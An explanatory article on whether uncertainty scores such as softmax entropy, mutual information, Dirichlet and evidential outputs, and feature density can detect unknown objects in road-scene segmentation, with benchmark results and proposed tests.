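Softmax entropy flags the kerb and mutual information flags the train, but neither flags the dog. A car should brake for the dog and drive over the gravel, but a perfect novelty score would flag both, so novelty isn't quite what the benchmarks test for either. Researchers call a new kind of object, such as the dog, a semantic shift, and a known class with an unfamiliar look, such as the gravel, a covariate shift.

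### What a classifier is uncertain about

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no small change to the scores will fix this. In their example, a network that has learned only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars. This is the feature overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured.

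Li and colleagues tested the argument on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of these photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. The scores showed much more uncertainty for these images, which are comparable to the kerb, than for other familiar ones. When the scores were used to separate them from images of unknown classes, the area under the ROC curve was only about 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

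The opposite error was common too. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, every score they tried did about as well as guessing. They also tested 14 networks at a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar. (This version of FPR95 runs the other way from the one in the road benchmarks, which fixes the share of anomalies caught.)

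Scores based on a network's features have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre relative to the usual spread, separated the dogs from the familiar images with an area under the ROC curve of 53.7%, where 50% is chance.

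They are also sceptical of retraining on images that stand in for unknown objects. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a varied set of other images, and it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes with an altered look. The retrained network that did so well on SegmentMeIfYouCan could have the same problem. It lost only one point of mIoU, but that was measured on ordinary Cityscapes images, which can't show whether it also became worse at labelling fog or gravel.

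Adding an extra output for "something else" helped in fewer cases. When the known classes were keyboards and porcupines and the examples of the unknown were cups and skyscrapers, it worked on bottles and cans but not on hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a case where the unknown is different every time.

### Does the uncertainty disappear with more data?

Model (epistemic) uncertainty, which concerns what the network has not learned, can't be a measure of novelty either, because it can fall to zero while novel objects remain. Li and colleagues argue this with a thought experiment about unlimited training data. Suppose an engineer could collect any number of ordinary street scenes, none with a dog in it. Eventually only one setting of the parameters would fit them all. The plausible models would then agree everywhere and epistemic uncertainty would be zero, even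 though a dog could still appear on the road.

They illustrated this with a small last layer that separates aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an ImageNet network. Like Kristiadi and colleagues, they put a Gaussian distribution over the last-layer weights. As they added training images, the Gaussian narrowed and detection fell to nearly the level of an ordinary network with fixed weights.

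This fits Raina and Schmah's results, which showed a large Bayesian advantage with only 5,000 training digits. The Cityscapes training images contain about six billion pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, but a network trained on street scenes is probably still closer to the data-rich end.

However, the thought experiment assumes that enough data determines what the model predicts everywhere. That is true of a small last layer on fixed features, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a simple example that it is not true of every model.

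Suppose there are two inputs, 0 and 1, and all the training data comes from input 0, where the labels are coin flips. At input 1 the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. No amount of data from input 0 reveals the bit, so the mutual information between the label and the bit at input 1 stays at log 2, or 0.69 nats. A single labelled example from input 1 would reduce it to zero.

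So a correct Bayesian calculation can still give uncertainty about something absent from the training data, however many ordinary scenes the model is trained on. This requires assumptions under which those scenes don't determine the answer at input 1. In D'Angelo and Henning's example with two candidate functions, a few observations were enough to determine the answer for every input.

Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement does not measure this lasting uncertainty. If training leads every member to the same answer, the disagreement goes to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. If the members fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement is noise from the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chose. In one experiment, the ensemble's estimate fell about a thousandfold while the true value didn't change.

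This argument is a better defense of the concept than of the methods. It also applies only when one of the model's labels is right for the unseen input. None of the 19 Cityscapes labels is right for a dog, and uncertainty about which one to choose is a strange way to express that.

### Labelling errors and anomalies on Fishyscapes

By 2021 the Fishyscapes team (Blum and colleagues) stressed that anomaly detection and uncertainty estimation are "very different principles". Their 2019 side test, which measured how well the scores found mislabelled pixels instead of anomalies, might show the difference. They ran it on a mixture of foggy streets, difficult driving scenes from many countries and 50 images from Mapillary.

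| Score | AP (%) | Largest J (%) | mIoU of the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.9 | 0.0 | 45.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Softmax entropy | 68.4 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 70.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 73.8 | 41.6 | 30.3 |

J is presumably Youden's J, the share of errors caught minus the share of correct pixels flagged. The table gives its largest value over all thresholds.

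Softmax has an AP of 67.4% for finding errors but only 1.8% for finding anomalies in the real Fishyscapes images. These scores aren't directly comparable because AP, unlike J, depends heavily on the share of pixels that are errors or anomalies. About 39% of the pixels in the error test were mislabelled, while only 0.3% of the pixels in the real Fishyscapes images are anomalous.

On FS Lost and Found, softmax caught 95% of the anomalous pixels while flagging 44.8% of the normal ones, so its J there is at least 50.2%, compared with 43.6% for errors. The images are different, so the comparison is rough, but by this measure softmax separated real anomalies from the street about as well as it separated its mistakes from its correct labels. The side test is therefore weak evidence that the scores suit one task and not the other.

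Dropout's lead over softmax is doubtful because the dropout network had a much lower mIoU. It probably mislabelled more pixels, which raises the AP of any score, even a random one. Softmax was slightly ahead on J. Blum and colleagues concluded that no method was significantly better than the others.

The two dropout scores can be compared more safely because they come from the same network and are evaluated on the same errors. Predictive entropy's AP was 3.4 points higher than mutual information's. That makes sense, since many errors happen where the label is ambiguous, and mutual information excludes this ambiguity.

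### A separate output for novelty

In 2018 Malinin and Gales argued that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are only meaningful for input that resembles the training data. They proposed a third kind, distributional uncertainty, for input that doesn't. To measure it, the network predicts a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities.

The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class, which Malinin and Gales compute from the logit as $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. With two classes and parameters of 50 and 50, the distribution is concentrated near a 50/50 split, with a standard deviation of 0.05. This suits a kerb, where the network has learned that the label is ambiguous. With parameters of 1 and 1, every split is equally likely and the standard deviation is 0.29, which suits an object unlike anything in the training data.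 Softmax gives 50/50 in both cases because it discards the overall level of the logits, which the Dirichlet distribution keeps.

Blum and colleagues built this into their segmentation network, Dirichlet DeepLab. They trained it to give concentrated distributions on known classes and flat ones on the void pixels of Cityscapes, which stood in for the unknown. They used the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread, as the anomaly score.

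On FS Lost and Found it had an AP of 34.3%, more than three times that of any other method in the 2019 comparison, but its FPR95 was 47.4%, slightly worse than softmax's. On FS Static the AP was 31.3% and the FPR95 was 84.6%, and on the first version of FS Web the FPR95 reached 93.6%, close to random. A high AP with such a high FPR95 means the score ranked some anomalous pixels near the top and others below most normal pixels.

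In the example pictures, Blum and colleagues saw the score distinguish anomalies from streets that merely looked unfamiliar, and took this as support for the idea of distributional uncertainty. The side test on labelling errors also supports this idea, because Dirichlet DeepLab had the lowest J of all the methods, 29.7%, as we would expect from a score that doesn't measure label uncertainty.

However, dropout did much better than this method on pasted objects. The method's training was often unstable and lowered mIoU by almost ten points. The team later suspected that the method had partly overfitted to particular kinds of object. These results don't rule out distributional uncertainty, but they don't show that a model can learn it from void pixels.

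### Counting evidence without examples of the unknown

Evidential deep learning also predicts a Dirichlet distribution, but without needing stand-ins. Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, tested it on the road benchmarks. The network treats each positive logit as evidence for its class and ignores negative ones. With 19 classes, the uncertainty is

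$$U = \frac{19}{19 + \sum_c \max(z_c, 0)}$$

which is 1 when there is no evidence at all and falls as evidence accumulates for any class.

With the invented logits from the kerb example, $U$ is 0.49 for the kerb (logits of 10 and 10) and 0.70 for the dog (6 and 2), so the dog looks more anomalous than the kerb, the reverse of the softmax result. This only works if the network assigns less evidence to a dog, and training doesn't guarantee that.

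Brosch and colleagues changed the usual training objective because they think the usual one encourages overconfidence. The table compares their DeepLabV3+ network with two of the baselines they list. They took the baselines from the benchmark, so the networks differ.

| Score (AP / FPR95, in %) | LostAndFound-NoKnown | FS Lost and Found, validation | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
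| Softmax entropy | 47.1 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 36.1 | 30.0 / 73.0 | 28.4 / 26.7 |
| Evidential uncertainty | 62.9 / 49.0 | 18.0 / 44.3 | 57.9 / 51.7 | 7.1 / 53.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 / 12.9 | 32.9 / 8.7 | 20.0 / 87.0 | 20.9 / 13.1 |

Compared with entropy, evidential uncertainty had almost twice the AP on RoadAnomaly21 but only a quarter of the AP on RoadObstacle21. Its FPR95 was worse than entropy's on three of the four datasets. The results also depend on small details of the training. Raising the weight of one part of the objective from 0.75 to 0.80 reduced the AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown from 62.9% to 27.4%.

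Accuracy also fell sharply. The DeepLabV3+ networks trained with the type of objective in the table had an average mIoU of 56.1%, compared with 80.1% after ordinary training. SegFormer, a transformer, lost only about 3.4 points and reached an AP of up to 64.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 42.1% on RoadObstacle21, but these are the best results from many configurations.

Hofman and colleagues found that evidential methods were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar input when tested on whole images. These results suggest that a network whose output can represent a lack of evidence doesn't reliably assign less evidence to unknown objects.

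### Feature density as epistemic uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, defend the link between epistemic uncertainty and novelty. They define epistemic uncertainty as a quantity that is high for an input the model has not seen before and falls once that input is added to the training set. Under this definition, training on more streets without dogs does not change the uncertainty about a dog, however many streets are added. The objection from unlimited data then applies to particular estimates of epistemic uncertainty, such as disagreement between models, and not to the concept.

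Their own estimate is a density score like the one Pearce and colleagues compared with softmax entropy. After ordinary training, they fit one Gaussian per class to the features and sum the Gaussians, weighting each by how common its class is. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. They measure aleatoric uncertainty separately, with softmax entropy.

Feature overlap would defeat this, so Mukhoti and colleagues constrain the network to make distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs:

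$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are constants. The lower bound stops the network from mapping two different inputs to the same features, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. In practice, limiting the size of the weight matrices encourages both bounds to hold in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

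The table shows the area under the ROC curve for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score (area under the ROC curve, in %) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Feature density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Mutual information, five networks | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

A single network with the density score matched an ensemble of five networks but beat softmax entropy by only 2 to 3.5 points, so a better estimate of epistemic uncertainty brought a modest gain here too.

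A more revealing test mixed clear digits with ones that people could read in several ways. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. It ranged from low to high for pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen, and could differ between networks trained on the same data. Feature density separated the clothing from the digits, but not the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. In two older network designs without the constraint, the clothing and the digits also overlapped in feature density.

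So Li and colleagues may have failed to separate dogs from cats partly because their network was unconstrained. But the constraint has a drawback on the road: if it preserves all differences between inputs, it preserves those between dry and wet asphalt as well as those between asphalt and a tyre.

### Does feature density work on streets?

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to DeepLabv3+ on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, using one Gaussian per class shared across all pixel positions. The method took about 264 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 876 for three networks and 1,577 for five dropout passes, and it was better at telling correct labels from wrong ones at most thresholds.

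In their example pictures, softmax entropy was high only along the edges of objects, while feature density was low across a whole mislabelled patch that entropy had missed. An anomaly detector needs this behaviour, but the test images contained only known classes, so the result doesn't show that the method finds unknown objects. *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (2022), however, cites a study in which methods of this type were less reliable than typical Bayesian ones under changed conditions and in segmentation.

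The Mahalanobis row in the table of road results is a closer test, because this score also fits Gaussians to the features of each class. Its FPR95 was 8.7% on the Fishyscapes validation images, about a quarter of entropy's, but 87.0% on RoadAnomaly21, not far from random. The Fishyscapes photographs look more like Cityscapes than the RoadAnomaly21 ones do, so the score probably responds to unfamiliar scenery as much as to unfamiliar objects. But it also did well on RoadObstacle21, where the road surfaces vary, so scenery can't fully explain the difference.

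Li and colleagues add a theoretical reason why density can mislead. Suppose normal data follows a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate density model of the normal data gives values far below 0 the same anomaly scores as values equally far above it, and its area under the ROC curve is about 86%. A badly wrong model that places the normal data far to the left gives larger values higher scores and reaches 92%.

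The accurate model does worse because the anomalies all lie on one side, and it has no information about this. In a similar experiment on ImageNet features, worsening the density model's fit to the familiar images steadily improved detection.

### The argument in 2026

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state the difference formally. If $p_{\text{id}}$ is the distribution of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}$ that of unfamiliar ones, the best possible detection score is

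$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

At any given false alarm rate, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs. The formula contains no labels and no model of how inputs relate to labels, so it doesn't depend on which class is right. It does depend on what the unfamiliar inputs look like, which a car maker doesn't know in advance.

Mutual information estimates what one group of researchers calls regret, rather than novelty. Regret is the extra error a network makes compared with the best possible predictor. The researchers measured it on CIFAR-10 test images that had each been labelled by about fifty people, so the labels show how ambiguous each image is. They then ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well each identified regret and, separately, by how well each detected unfamiliar images.

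The two rankings were almost unrelated. Their correlation was 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for clearly different ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Repeating the regret test with other random starting weights gave nearly the same ranking (0.93), so chance doesn't explain the low correlation. But the correlation varies with the data. It had a median of 0.21 on a group of image collections from fields such as microscopy, and was 0.64 and 0.47 on a task of guessing people's ages from photographs.

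This is the best evidence that estimating regret and detecting novelty are separate abilities, but Paplhám and colleagues measured regret only on familiar images. Their results show that estimating regret well on those images doesn't make a method good at detecting novelty, but they can't show how uncertain an ideal model would be about a dog.

Researchers still disagree about whether detecting unfamiliar input is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues call an input from an unseen distribution the prototypical case of ignorance, and they use detection as a standard test. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) also uses it, but notes Li and colleagues' objection. Its method predicts a set of plausible probabilities, which should widen on unfamiliar input.

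*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects the test, arguing that whether an input is unusual is unrelated to whether a model has learned the right label. It still reports detection results in an appendix, where an ensemble version of its own method performs best.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) takes a practical position between the two. On CIFAR-10, mutual information detected unfamiliar images better than two other measures of epistemic uncertainty, but another measure can be better for deciding which predictions to trust. A car has to do both, and may need a separate score for each.

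### Observations that would separate the two views

Much of the dispute is about how to define epistemic uncertainty. If it means disagreement between models about known labels, it isn't novelty, but if it means whatever is high for unseen input, it is close to novelty by definition, and mutual information is just a poor measure of it. The remaining factual question is whether a network trained on 19 classes contains the information needed to recognise a new object, and whether a better uncertainty estimate can extract it.

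One test would be to freeze a segmentation network and train a linear classifier on its features, using the true positions of the anomalies. This would be useless in a car, but it would show how much information the features contain. If the classifier found tyres with few false alarms and mutual information did not, better scores might help. If the classifier also failed, no score based on those features could succeed.

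Li and colleagues ran this test on images, with mixed results. Even with the largest pre-trained network, DINOv2, the linear classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect area under the ROC curve on the hardest set of unfamiliar images. The practical detectors did worse than the classifier, so they also failed to use some of the information in the features. For a Mahalanobis detector, keeping only the most useful features raised the area by more than ten points on average. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so an engineer would have to know the anomalies beforehand to choose the right features.

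Another test would add ordinary streets to the training data in steps, with no new kinds of object, and track the uncertainty score separately on rare known classes, such as trains, and on anomalies, such as dogs. If the concept is sound and the estimates are improving, uncertainty should fall on trains but stay high on dogs, and detection should improve. If Li and colleagues are right, uncertainty should fall on both. Kendall and Gal ran a limited version of this test on CamVid. When they trained on more of the images, epistemic uncertainty fell on other street scenes but stayed high on photographs of indoor rooms, as the concept requires. But CamVid is small, and an indoor photograph is unfamiliar throughout, so the result is weak evidence about a dog in a street. In a larger test, the added streets should resemble the old ones, because more varied streets also improve the features.

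The definition used by Mukhoti and colleagues suggests a third test, which is to add a few labelled tyres to the training set as a new class. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should then drop for tyres but stay high for dogs and cardboard boxes. If it dropped for all of them, or for none, it would be measuring something other than what the network has seen.
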